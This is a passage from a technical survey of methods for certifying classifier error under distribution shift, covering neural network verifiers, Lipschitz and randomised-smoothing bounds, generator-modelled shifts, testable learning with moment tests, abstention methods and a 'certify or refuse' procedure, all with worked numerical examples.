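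Chen and Xia try to remove the upward bias. They split each sample in half and measure the distance between the two halves, which is due to sampling alone. They subtract the squares of these distances from the squared distances between source and target halves. In simulations with 70 features, the corrected estimate stayed close to the true distance, while the ordinary one was far too high. However, the corrected estimate can fall below the true distance, and its guarantee holds only above an unspecified sample size. It is a better estimate of W₁ but cannot replace the upper confidence bound in a certificate.

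A developer can also reduce the number of dimensions by comparing the network's output scores instead of the images. With a single score between 0 and 1, 10,000 images from each hospital are enough to bound W₁ to within about 0.03 when nothing has shifted. The condition on labels then requires the probability of tumour at a given score to be the same at both hospitals and to change slowly as the score changes. Covariate shift in the images does not guarantee this. If a new stain raises the scores of healthy patches from 0.1 to 0.4 and leaves those of tumour patches unchanged, the probability of tumour at a score of 0.4 is lower than it was at the old hospitals.

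## From verifying a network to bounding its risk under shift

For each source image, the dual certificate in the previous section needs a lower bound on the distance to the nearest image that the network misclassifies. Testing many nearby images cannot provide this bound because, as Gokavarapu and colleagues point out, a failed attack does not show that a network is robust. A neural network verifier is a program that can prove a property of every input in a set, even an infinite set.

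The user gives the verifier a network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should satisfy. The most common property is that the network predicts the same class for every input within distance r of a given image. The verifier proves the property, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer. If it proves that the network predicts the correct class for all of these inputs, the image is certified correct at radius r.

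### Bound propagation on a small network

Consider a network with two inputs and two ReLU units, whose output is the lead of class A over class B:

lead = 1.2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At the input (0, 0) the lead is 1.2, so the network predicts A. Does it predict A whenever both inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5?

Interval bound propagation computes a range for each quantity, one layer at a time. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs between 0 and 1. The lead is therefore at least 1.2 − 1 − 1 = −0.8, which does not rule out B.

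This bound is too low because the two units cannot both output 1 for the same input. A linear relaxation does better by keeping track of how each unit depends on the inputs. When s lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(s) is never above the straight line (s + 1)/2. The two outputs therefore add up to at most

(x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁ + 1 ≤ 1.5

The lead is then at least −0.3, which still does not rule out B. Splitting the problem into cases settles it:

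- If x₁ + x₂ is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 1.
- If x₁ + x₂ is positive or zero and x₁ − x₂ is negative, the second unit outputs 0 and the first at most 1.
- If neither is negative, the outputs add up to 2x₁, which is at most 1.

The lead is at least 0.2 in every case, so the network always answers A. Verifiers call this method branch and bound.

Both relaxations are sound. They allow every output that the real units can produce, along with some that they cannot, so the computed minimum is never above the true one, and a positive computed minimum certifies the radius. But the relaxations are incomplete, because the computed minimum can be negative when the true one is positive. In this example, around (0, 0), intervals can certify any radius below 0.3, the linear relaxation any radius below 0.4, and case splitting any radius below 0.6.

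### Why exact verification can take exponential time

If k units can each be on or off, there are up to 2^k cases, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 units. Branch and bound often skips most of them, but no known method is fast on every network.

The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. A unit that computes ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) outputs 0 if at least one of three yes-or-no variables is 1, and outputs 1 if all three are 0. With one such unit per condition, whether all the conditions can hold at once becomes a question about the network's output. This puzzle is 3-SAT, a standard example of a problem with no known fast method. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 networks of this kind, which test whether verifiers give the right answers.

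Gokavarapu and colleagues state that any verifier that always settles the question must take exponential time in the worst case. This depends on the unstated assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The competition's main track had 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxations with branch and bound, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

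These totals do not show what share of an ordinary test set a verifier can certify, because the organisers of several benchmarks removed questions that simple methods could answer. Results also varied between tasks:

| Task | Network parameters | Questions | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |
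| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| ImageNet photographs, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is large, but some of the questions about it allowed only a single pixel to change. The transformers had only two or three layers, but their operations are harder to bound than ReLU units. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. This is weak evidence, because few of those questions have counterexamples that could expose a false proof, and ACT gave wrong answers on other tasks.

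Language models are also transformers, but far larger. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the transformers in the table. The competition's language task avoids verifying the language model itself. The model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier examines only a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that reads the list. Each proof covers a box around the paraphrases generated for the benchmark, and other paraphrases may fall outside it.

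A certificate that uses a verifier also depends on the verifier being correct. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including one from α,β-CROWN. The organisers reject a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so they may have missed some false proofs. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run a network. In the long term, Ladner and colleagues want to require tools to output their proofs.

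### From certified images to target risk

Suppose the shift preserves labels and moves images by at most ρ on average, meaning that the transport distance W₁ is at most ρ when only examples with the same label can be paired. The network can be wrong on a moved image only if the original was not certified correct at radius r or the image moved farther than r.

Markov's inequality limits how often images can move that far. If more than a share ρ/r of them moved farther than r, the average movement would exceed ρ. Adding the two possibilities gives

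R_Q(f) ≤ share of source examples not certified correct at radius r + ρ/r

For example, if the verifier certifies 70% of source images at r = 0.5 and ρ is 0.05, the target error is at most 30% + 10% = 40%.

An image counts as uncertified if the verifier runs out of time on it. The developer measures the uncertified share on a sample, so the bound also needs a Hoeffding margin, and r must be chosen in advance.

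The bound is a special case of the dual certificate, with a penalty of 1/r per unit of movement. If the verifier can certify an image only at a smaller distance s, the dual certificate counts it as 1 − s/r of an error rather than a full error. In the example, suppose the verifier can certify two thirds of the uncertified images as correct at distance 0.25. These images make up 20% of the sample and count as half an error each, so the bound falls from 40% to 30%.

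Ladner and colleagues report certified accuracies for CIFAR-10 networks whose training was designed to make them easier to certify. Distance here is the largest change in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two rows apply the bound, without the sampling margin:

| | Trained for radius 2/255 | Trained for radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.5% | 57.2% |
| Certified correct at that radius | 66.0% | 35.5% |
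| Bound on target error, ρ = 0.2/255 | 44% | 67% |
| Bound on target error, ρ = 1/255 | 84% | 77% |

Random guessing has an error rate of 90% on this task, so all four bounds are informative, though not strong. The network trained for the larger radius is much less accurate, but its bound is smaller once ρ exceeds about 0.8/255.

If the developer can declare that no image moves farther than r, the term ρ/r disappears from the bound. For example, a tint that adds 1/255 to every pixel value moves no image farther than 2/255, so the first network's error is at most 34%, compared with 84% when the developer knows only the average movement.

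### Comparison with a global Lipschitz constant

The certificate of Gokavarapu and colleagues uses the network only through its Lipschitz constant L, the most that the lead of the correct class can change per unit of movement. With the margin loss from the previous section, which is zero when the lead is at least m, the penalty is ρL/m. For L = 100, m = 1 and ρ = 0.05, the penalty is 5, which makes the bound vacuous. Raising m to 50 reduces the penalty to 0.10, the same as ρ/r in the example, but then every image on which the correct class leads by less than 50 counts as at least partly wrong.

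Software usually computes an upper limit on L by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input. In the small network, with distance measured as the larger of the changes in the two inputs, the first layer can double a change, and the second can double it again by adding two units together. The product is 4, although the true constant is 2. If each layer's factor were twice too large, the limit for ten layers would be about 1,000 times too large. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues note in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) that the constants become extremely large for deep networks.

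Even the exact constant can certify a smaller radius than a verifier, because it uses the network's steepest slope at every input. At (−1, 0), the small network again has a lead of 1.2, and both ReLU units stay off for every input within 0.5 of that point. The exact constant certifies any radius below 1.2/2 = 0.6, while interval bound propagation certifies any radius below 0.8.

However, a verifier has to check each source image separately, whereas a Lipschitz bound needs only one calculation per network. To measure certified accuracy on six networks, including the two in the table, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN 60,000 times, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. The 2,994 runs that reached the limit took about 35 days of computing in total.

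### Adding noise instead of inspecting the network

Kumar and colleagues avoid inspecting the network by having the model alter each input at random before classifying it, for example by adding Gaussian noise to every pixel. Their proof has three steps:

1. Take two inputs at distance t from each other. After the random alteration, each has a distribution of possible versions, and the total variation distance between these distributions is at most ψ(t). For any fixed label, the probability of a correct answer therefore differs by at most ψ(t) between the two inputs.
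2. Pair source examples with target examples that have the same label. The accuracies on the source and the target then differ by at most the average of ψ(t) over the pairs.
3. The function ψ is increasing and concave, so this average is at most ψ(ρ).

The altered model's accuracy therefore falls by at most ψ(ρ), whatever the size of the network. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and Euclidean distance,

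ψ(t) = 2Φ(t/(2σ)) − 1

where Φ is the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, accuracy falls by at most 8 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues describe the shift as covariate shift, but they set the distance between examples with different labels to infinity. The theorem is therefore about label-preserving shift.

The drawback is that the model has to classify noisy images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 28 in Euclidean distance, or 280 times the shift it protects against. Even with this much noise, the guarantee is weak for a change that affects every pixel. The tint of 1/255 from the previous section moves a 96 × 96 image by 0.65, so the guarantee only limits the loss of accuracy to 48 points. More noise would lower this limit but make the images harder to classify.

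Adding noise to pixels is more useful when only some images change. On CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues simulated an attacker who altered only the images that needed the smallest changes to be misclassified. An ordinary network's accuracy fell far below the certified accuracy of the network with added noise, for the same average change per image.

Averaging a model's predictions over many noisy copies of an input can also certify that input. *Certifiable Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues) adds the noise to the network's internal features. For two classes, if the average score p of the correct class is above ½, the averaged prediction stays correct for any change in the features smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this radius is 0.64. The result does not bound target risk on its own, but it could supply the certified share in the bound based on Markov's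 inequality. For that, ρ would have to limit how far the features move, whereas a scanner's specification may limit only how far pixel values drift.

### Colour, hue and brightness

A colour change can alter thousands of pixels and still have only a few parameters. Kumar and colleagues describe a colour shift by a vector of three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The shift multiplies each colour's values by 2 to the power of its number, then rescales the image so that its brightest value is 1. For example, (1, −1, 0) doubles red and halves green before rescaling. The distance between two images is the length of the vector that turns one into the other, or infinite if no vector does.

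The model can now add noise to three parameters instead of thousands of pixels. The formula for ψ is the same, but σ can be much larger. With σ = 10, a value Kumar and colleagues used, the shift (1, −1, 0) has length 1.41 and reduces accuracy by at most 5.6 points.

For some shifts, a suitable random alteration reduces the loss to zero. Suppose the model picks one of the three colour channels at random, rescales it to a maximum of 1 and discards the other two. A colour shift only multiplies each channel by a constant, which the rescaling removes, so the altered images have the same distribution before and after the shift. Rotating all hues by a random angle does the same for hue shifts. Using these alterations with a 110-layer ResNet, Kumar and colleagues certified, at 99.9% confidence, CIFAR-10 accuracies of 87.1% under colour shifts and 87.9% under hue shifts, whatever the size of the shift.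 Computing a certificate from 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds.

For brightness and saturation, the model draws two parameters uniformly between 0 and a. A shift of size ρ then lowers accuracy by at most ρ/a, so the certified accuracy falls linearly as the shift grows. Kumar and colleagues used a = 12 in one experiment. At that setting, adding an image's mean brightness to every pixel before rescaling is a shift of 1 and lowers accuracy by at most 8.3 percentage points.

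These guarantees require the shift to have exactly the declared form. A new stain that darkens cell nuclei but leaves the background unchanged does not multiply a whole channel by a constant, so the distance is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Even rounding the shifted pixel values to whole numbers technically breaks the condition.

### Shifts modelled by a generator

Shifts such as fog and snow have no simple formula, so Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) learn them from examples in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*. They train a generator, a network that takes an image and a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and outputs a shifted version of the image. Changing the code changes the shift, for example by making the fog thinner or thicker.

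The generator's output is then connected to the classifier's input, and the two are treated as a single network. For a fixed image, the verifier checks that this network gives the correct label for every latent code within distance δ of the image's typical code.

The generator's last layer makes this difficult because it uses one sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, for each of the 784 pixel values of a digit image or the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Wu and colleagues first enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines. If the verifier finds a counterexample that depends on values the real sigmoids cannot produce, their method adds a bent line to exclude it and tries again. For one digit classifier, the average δ they could prove was 0.104 with straight lines alone, 0.139 with branch and bound, and 0.157 with their method.

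They tested 100 correctly classified images for each shift. This is how many they could certify for some of the shifts:

| Shift | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, digits | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Shear (slanting), digits | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Rotation, digits | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Fog, CIFAR-10 | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Blur, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 99 | 94 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the meaning of δ depends on the generator and on the image.

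These counts can also bound target risk. The digit classifier was 97.9% accurate, and 76% of its correct answers were certified at δ = 0.1, so about 74% of all images were both correctly classified and certified. If the generator can produce every target image from a source image within this δ, the target error is at most 26%. Allowing for sampling error, since the sample had only 100 images, raises the bound to about 40%.

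The guarantee depends on the generator's quality, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. If a generator returned every image unchanged, the verifier would certify every correctly classified image, whatever happened at the new hospital. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that, under favourable training conditions, a generator can closely approximate the true shifted images with high probability. But the verifier's proof covers only the generated images, so the classifier could still be wrong on a real image that differs slightly from all of them. Closing this gap would require verifying a small region around every generated image and adding the share of target images outside these regions to the bound. Estimating that share requires examples of the actual shift.

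Counterexamples are useful even without a guarantee. A developer can look at the generated image and judge whether the classifier failed on a realistic input or the generator produced an unrealistic one.

Verification can also reveal differences between classifiers that accuracy on shifted images does not. Wu and colleagues compared several training methods on sheared digits. Two of the classifiers had similar accuracies on generated images, 78.7% and 79.5%. Wu and colleagues then tried to prove, for 500 correctly classified images, that shear with δ = 0.1 could not change the prediction to a particular wrong class. They succeeded for 37.0% of images with the first classifier and 73.8% with the second. Training on generated shifts worked best, with 96.5% accuracy and 86.6% of images certified.

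*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that this method gives guarantees without a probability of error, unlike randomised smoothing, which earlier researchers had applied to generated shifts. Verifiers have also become faster. In the 2026 competition, six tools settled all 72 questions about a generator of sheared digits joined to a classifier, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. The combined networks had fewer than a million parameters.

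A physical model of the shift can replace the learned generator. One of the competition's tasks concerns a camera moving through a room. The benchmark uses a dense three-dimensional scan to calculate the range of values each pixel can take during a small movement, and the verifier checks every image within those ranges. The winner settled 99 of the 100 questions, but they covered movements as small as 0.01 millimetres.

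## Algorithms that test the shift and may refuse to certify

A verifier can stop without an answer when a proof is out of reach, and a procedure that certifies risk under shift can have the same option. It inspects the unlabelled target inputs, then either gives a guarantee or refuses. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define what such a procedure must achieve. It receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and it either rejects or outputs a classifier. It has to meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

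- Soundness: if the algorithm accepts, the classifier's target error is at most ε plus a term that depends on the joint error λ.
- Completeness: if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the algorithm accepts.

Completeness rules out an algorithm that is sound only because it always rejects. If a shift is harmless, soundness and completeness allow the algorithm to either accept or reject.

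The developer does not have to declare a radius or assume anything about the target inputs, but most of the results assume that the source inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian or independent fair coin flips.

### Comparing moments

A moment is the average of a product of features, and its degree is the number of features in the product, counting repeats. Klivans and colleagues' general algorithm estimates every target moment up to a chosen degree and rejects if any differs too much from the corresponding source moment. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the source labels and classifies by the polynomial's sign.

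This test can accept a large shift. Suppose there are three features, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of the others in the source. In the target, the third feature always equals the product of the other two. The total variation distance is 0.5, because half of the eight possible inputs never occur in the target. But the average of every feature and of every product of two features is still zero, so a test of degree 2 cannot detect the shift. If the class contains only classifiers that copy one feature, the shift does not change how often any two of them disagree, which is on half the inputs in both distributions.

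Most classifiers are not low-degree polynomials, so the proof bounds each one between two polynomials. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) summarises the simplest version, which comes from Chandrasekaran and colleagues' work on discrepancy tests. Let the labels be 0 and 1, let f be the learned classifier, and let h* be the classifier with the lowest joint error. Suppose two polynomials l and u of degree k satisfy l(x) ≤ h*(x) ≤ u(x) for every input x, and the average gap between them on the source is at most ε.

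1. Where f outputs 1, it disagrees with h* when h* is 0, so the disagreement is 1 − h*, which is at most 1 − l. Where f outputs 0, the disagreement is h*, which is at most u. The share of target inputs on which they disagree is therefore at most the target average of f·(1 − l) + (1 − f)·u.
2. This average is a weighted sum of moments of degree at most k, some of them with f as an extra factor. The algorithm has checked that all of these are nearly the same in the source and the target, so the source average is nearly the same too.
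3. On the source, the expression exceeds the actual disagreement by at most u − l, which averages at most ε.

The disagreement between f and h* therefore rises by little more than ε from source to target. Substituting this into Ben-David and colleagues' proof gives

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + λ + ε + a small allowance for the comparison of moments

The developer never needs to know h* or the two polynomials, because the test covers every polynomial of degree k at once.

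For example, the polynomials l and u can be built from a decision tree, which tests one feature at a time, by cutting off every branch after ten tests. Replacing the missing branches with 0 gives l, and replacing them with 1 gives u. Both are polynomials of degree 10, because whether an input reaches a given branch depends on at most ten features. If the tree has 50 leaves and the features are fair coin flips, at most 50 branches are missing and an input reaches each with probability 1/1,024, so the average gap between l and u is at most 4.9%.

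For the patient record with 40 yes-or-no fields, the test must compare about 1.2 billion products of up to ten fields, each with and without the factor f. This is far fewer than the number of possible records, but still too many to be practical.

### Running times and lower bounds

Klivans and colleagues prove the following running times, where d is the number of features. O omits a constant factor in the exponent, and Õ also omits logarithmic factors.

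| Classifiers | Source inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, boundary through the origin | Log-concave (such as Gaussian), standardised | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Linear, with λ = 0 | Gaussian | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| Linear, any λ | Gaussian or coin flips | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of ℓ linear classifiers | Gaussian or coin flips | d^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Coin flips | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

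With 100 features and ε = 0.1, and ignoring the hidden factors, an exponent of 1/ε² gives 100^100 steps, while an exponent of log(1/ε) gives about 40,000.

The faster method for linear classifiers uses moments only when one label is rare in the source. If both labels are reasonably common, the labelled examples determine the boundary almost exactly. The algorithm then counts the target inputs that fall where the remaining candidate boundaries disagree, and rejects if there are too many. For example, with two Gaussian features and a boundary through the origin known to within 1 degree either way, this region contains about 1.1% of the source. The algorithm would reject if the region contained 20% of the target.

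If nearly all source examples have the same label, they reveal little about the direction of the boundary. The other label might be common in a remote region where many target inputs lie. The algorithm therefore compares moments up to a degree of order log(1/ε). Passing this test limits how many target inputs can lie far out in any direction, so always predicting the common label is safe.

Some classes have no efficient algorithm of this kind. One is the class of monotone classifiers, whose output never falls from 1 to 0 when a feature increases. Klivans and colleagues prove that, once the number of features d is large enough, any algorithm satisfying both conditions for this class needs at least 2^(0.04d) source or target examples, even if some monotone classifier is perfect on both distributions. With 1,000 features, that is about 1.1 trillion examples. The same lower bound holds for classifiers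 that output 1 inside a convex region when the source distribution is Gaussian. Learning these classes without a shift is also slow, but the running time grows only as about 2^√d.

### Neural networks

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to networks that predict a number. Error is the square root of the average squared difference between the prediction and the label. An accepted network's target error is at most the sum of the lowest source error in the class, λ and ε.

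Their proof uses one polynomial that stays close to the network at every point within some distance of the origin, instead of two polynomials that enclose it. Listing all the products of features would be too slow, so the algorithm computes the comparisons it needs directly from pairs of examples, using a function called a kernel. The algorithm accepts only if the polynomial features vary in nearly the same way in the source and the target.

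For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and bounded source inputs, the running time is polynomial in the number of features, the largest label and 1/ε. For deeper networks with general Lipschitz units, the running time includes 2 raised to a power of about k√k · 2^(t−1)/ε, where k is the number of units in the first hidden layer and t is the number of layers of weights. For k = 16, t = 3 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is 2,560 before constants and logarithmic factors. The method is therefore far too slow for image networks and language models.

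The theorem also requires a limit on the size of the target labels or on one of their moments of degree higher than 2. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that such an assumption is necessary. To see why, suppose the second of two features is always 0 in the source, where the label equals the first feature. The rules x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both in the class and fit the source perfectly. In the target, x₂ is 1,000 for one input in a million and 0 for the rest.

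A sample of 10,000 target inputs misses the rare value 99% of the time. It then looks like a source sample, so the algorithm must accept to satisfy completeness. The two rules differ by 2,000 at the rare input, so any prediction there is at least 1,000 away from one of them. The input has probability one in a million, so under that rule it adds at least 1,000²/1,000,000 = 1 to the average squared error, although λ is 0 under either rule. Larger samples do not help, because the rare value could be larger and rarer. Limiting the size of the labels to 10 would rule out the example.

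### What acceptance guarantees

Testing the inputs does not remove λ from the guarantee. Klivans and colleagues prove that the target error must grow at least in proportion to λ. Their proof uses a target with unchanged inputs and reversed labels, like the earlier hospital with the opposite codes. Completeness requires the algorithm to accept this target, even though λ is 1. The developer therefore still has to declare a limit on λ, as with Ben-David and colleagues' inequality.

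The size of the λ term varies between results. Suppose there is no shift and the best classifier in the class has 5% error, so λ is 10%. Klivans and colleagues' general theorem guarantees a target error of at most 32λ + ε, which is vacuous here because 32λ is 320%. The version with the enclosing polynomials guarantees at most 15% + ε, where 15% is three times the best classifier's error.

Stavropoulos reduces this to λ + ε, or 10% + ε, by changing the condition for acceptance. The algorithm must output a possibly randomised predictor for which the quantity S introduced earlier is at most ε. This stronger guarantee is at least as hard to achieve as ordinary learning, because when there is no shift, an efficient algorithm for it also yields an efficient algorithm for ordinary learning with an error of at most 5% + ε. For linear classifiers with Gaussian inputs, Stavropoulos proves that a broad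 family of algorithms, including those based on gradient descent or moments, takes at least d^Ω(1/ε) time, where Ω hides a constant factor.

### Tolerating small shifts

Moment tests can reject a target because of a few outliers that barely affect the error rate. Suppose a feature has a standard normal distribution, but a faulty instrument records it as 100 for one in 10,000 patients at the target hospital. These records can change the error rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. But they raise the average fourth power of the feature from 3 to about 10,003, so a test of degree 4 rejects the whole hospital.

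Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, make this criticism of earlier algorithms, and propose tests that also accept when the total variation distance is at most a constant times ε. Their method removes outliers instead of rejecting at once:

1. Search for a low-degree polynomial whose average square is much larger on the target than on the source.
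2. Find a cut-off above which the squared polynomial is far more common in the target, and remove the inputs above it.
3. Repeat until no such polynomial remains.

Each step removes many target inputs for every source input it would remove. In the example, the method can remove the readings of 100 and keep almost everything else. The moments of the remaining inputs only need to stay within a constant multiple of the source moments, which is enough for a small squared error on the source to imply a small squared error on the target.

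Acceptance is still guaranteed only for small total variation distances, so the algorithm may reject a hospital's data because of a faint scanner tint that affects no prediction. Some tests have broader acceptance guarantees for particular classes of predictors. For linear classifiers through the origin, Klivans and colleagues' test can accept any standardised log-concave target, however far it is from the source in total variation.

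### Abstaining on single inputs

An algorithm need not reject a whole hospital because some of its images are unusual if the classifier can abstain on those images. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies algorithms that output a classifier and a set of inputs on which it will answer. The share of source inputs on which the classifier abstains, plus the share of target inputs it answers wrongly, must be at most ε.

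The algorithm cannot guarantee an answer on any fixed share of target points, because they may be unlike anything in the source. But its abstention rate on the target exceeds its rate on the source by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions.

Rejectron trains a classifier on the source, then searches the class for another classifier that agrees with the first on source inputs but often disagrees with it on target inputs. It abstains wherever the two disagree and continues the search on the remaining inputs. DIS² trains its critic to find the same kind of disagreement, but uses it to raise a bound on the error of a classifier that never abstains.

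The guarantee assumes that one labelling rule in the class is correct on both distributions, so the true rule is among the candidates. If the search finds no candidate that often disagrees with the classifier on the answered target inputs, the true rule cannot often disagree with it there either. This holds even if an adversary who knows the classifier picks the target inputs. For example, a spammer might find one image that the classifier gets wrong and send it thousands of times. A single copy might look normal, but the copies form a cluster that is visible in the unlabelled target sample.

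With VC dimension v and n examples from each distribution, ε shrinks as √(v/n), which is slower than the v/n rate of ordinary learning. For v = 10 and n = 10,000, these are about 3.2% and 0.1%, ignoring constants and logarithms. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable. They also show that if the best classifier has an error of η on both distributions, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and abstentions together stay below the order of √η. For η = 1%, √η is 10%.

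One experiment used a classifier trained on real images of lower-case handwritten letters and a target that also included capitals. A simplified version of the method that does not use the labels to decide where to abstain was highly accurate on the letters it answered and abstained mostly on capitals. It also did well when the target contained many copies of misclassified letters.

Rejectron needs a subroutine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any labelled sample, and this task is computationally hard even for linear classifiers. Goel and colleagues avoid the subroutine for several classes of classifiers by using their outlier removal to decide where to abstain. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues make this faster by searching for outliers separately among the inputs that the classifier labels 1 and those it labels 0. When the classifier is the sign of a degree-2 polynomial,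 the features are coin flips and the error is constant, this reduces the running time from exponential to polynomial in d.

They also give a sharper bound on the share of target inputs answered wrongly. If λ_P and λ_Q are the source and target parts of λ, and the system may abstain on a share η of the source, the bound is

λ_Q + (λ_P + lowest source error)/η + ε

If all three errors are 1%, the bound is 21% + ε for η = 10% and 11% + ε for η = 20%.

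Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that, with no assumptions about the source, abstaining on single inputs is computationally equivalent to accepting or rejecting a whole target, although it looks much harder. An algorithm that rejects a target has detected a difference between the source and target samples. Their method uses such differences to divide the inputs into regions. It abstains in regions that contain almost only target inputs, and may give any answer in regions that contain almost no target inputs. In the remaining regions the accept-or-reject algorithm accepts, so its classifier is accurate there.

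Because of the equivalence, known hardness results also apply to whole-target tests. Without assumptions about the source, such as those in the table, testing even linear classifiers is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory. Klivans, Patel and colleagues show that linear classifiers have an efficient algorithm for any source and target if, before seeing the target, the algorithm can query the labels of inputs it chooses.

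### Certifying a minimum share of answers

A system that may abstain can satisfy these guarantees and still be useless. If the total variation distance between two hospitals' patient distributions is 0.90, the system may abstain on nearly every patient. The guarantee also bounds wrong answers as a share of all inputs, so if the system answers 6% of inputs and ε is 5%, five out of six answers could be wrong.

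Liu and colleagues' *Certify or Refuse* presents a procedure that looks for a confidence threshold for answering that provably meets two requirements. The system must answer at least a share β of target inputs, called the coverage floor, and the error rate among those answers must not exceed α.

Some requirements are impossible to meet however much data the developer has. Suppose the system has an error rate of 2% on half the target inputs and 30% on the other half, and the error rate among its answers must not exceed α = 10%. To answer as many inputs as possible, it should answer the easy half first and then add hard inputs until the error rate among its answers reaches 10%. This happens when it answers 70% of all inputs, so it cannot meet a minimum answer rate above 70%.

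The amount of data needed depends on how far β is below this limit. Let s be that distance, and let κ be the amount by which the error rate on the last inputs added exceeds α. In the example, κ is 0.20. Apart from constants and logarithms, certification needs

β/(κs)² labelled source examples and β/s² unlabelled target inputs

For β = 60%, s is 0.10, and these formulas give 1,500 and 60. For β = 65%, they give 6,500 and 260. Liu and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can use substantially fewer when given only a cap on the density ratio. A procedure given the exact density ratios can achieve these rates under some further conditions on the available thresholds.

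When the ratios are unknown, the developer again assumes that they are constant within cells. The procedure then works as follows:

1. Use part of the data to estimate the density ratio in each cell.
2. For each candidate threshold, average w·(L − α) over fresh labelled source examples, counting unanswered ones as zero. Here w is the estimated ratio and L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With exact ratios, the expected value is zero or less precisely when the target error rate among answers is at most α. The upper confidence limit must therefore lie below zero by an allowance for errors in the ratios.
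3. On fresh target inputs, check that the lower confidence limit for the share answered is at least β.
4. Certify a threshold that passes both checks, or refuse and report which check failed.

More labelled source data may help if the check on errors fails, and the developer may need more target inputs if the check on coverage fails. Neither kind of data helps when the requirement is impossible to meet.

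The calculation excludes examples the system does not answer, so extreme density ratios among them do little harm. In one family of simulations, the amount of source data needed had a rank correlation of 0.94 with a measure of how uneven the ratios were among answered examples, but a correlation of only 0.03 with the effective sample size for the whole distribution.

In the audit of 1,024 simulated configurations described earlier, the procedure with estimated ratios issued certificates in 8. Simpler methods issued certificates in more configurations, but unreliably. A method that treated the estimated error and coverage as exact issued them in all 1,024, and its failure rate was significantly too high in 662. Weighted conformal prediction, which was not designed to guarantee both properties together, issued certificates in 40 configurations and failed too often in all of them.

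Estimating the ratios takes many more examples than knowing them exactly. In one configuration, the version with exact ratios certified every time with 16,384 examples, while the version with estimated ratios needed 1,048,576. At that larger sample size, the version with estimated ratios certified every time with four cells, 72% of the time with eight, and never with 16 or more. A developer who uses more cells to make the assumption of constant ratios more plausible may therefore be unable to certify anything.

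Liu and colleagues also tried the procedure on real question answering. The labelled source was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and the target was NewsQA, which asks about news articles. The system had to answer at least 60% of the questions with at most 10% of the answers wrong. The procedure refused to certify in all 1,000 runs with Llama-3-8B and all 1,000 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

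Target labels, used only afterwards, indicated that the requirement could not be met. At an error rate of 10%, Llama could answer about 5% of the questions and DeepSeek about 21%. The method that treated its estimates as exact issued a certificate for Llama in 99.9% of runs. All of these certificates were false, and 27.8% of the answers were wrong. The refusals were therefore justified, but a procedure that always refuses would have done equally well, so this experiment does not show that the procedure can certify a useful system on real data.

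## Prediction sets and risk control under shift

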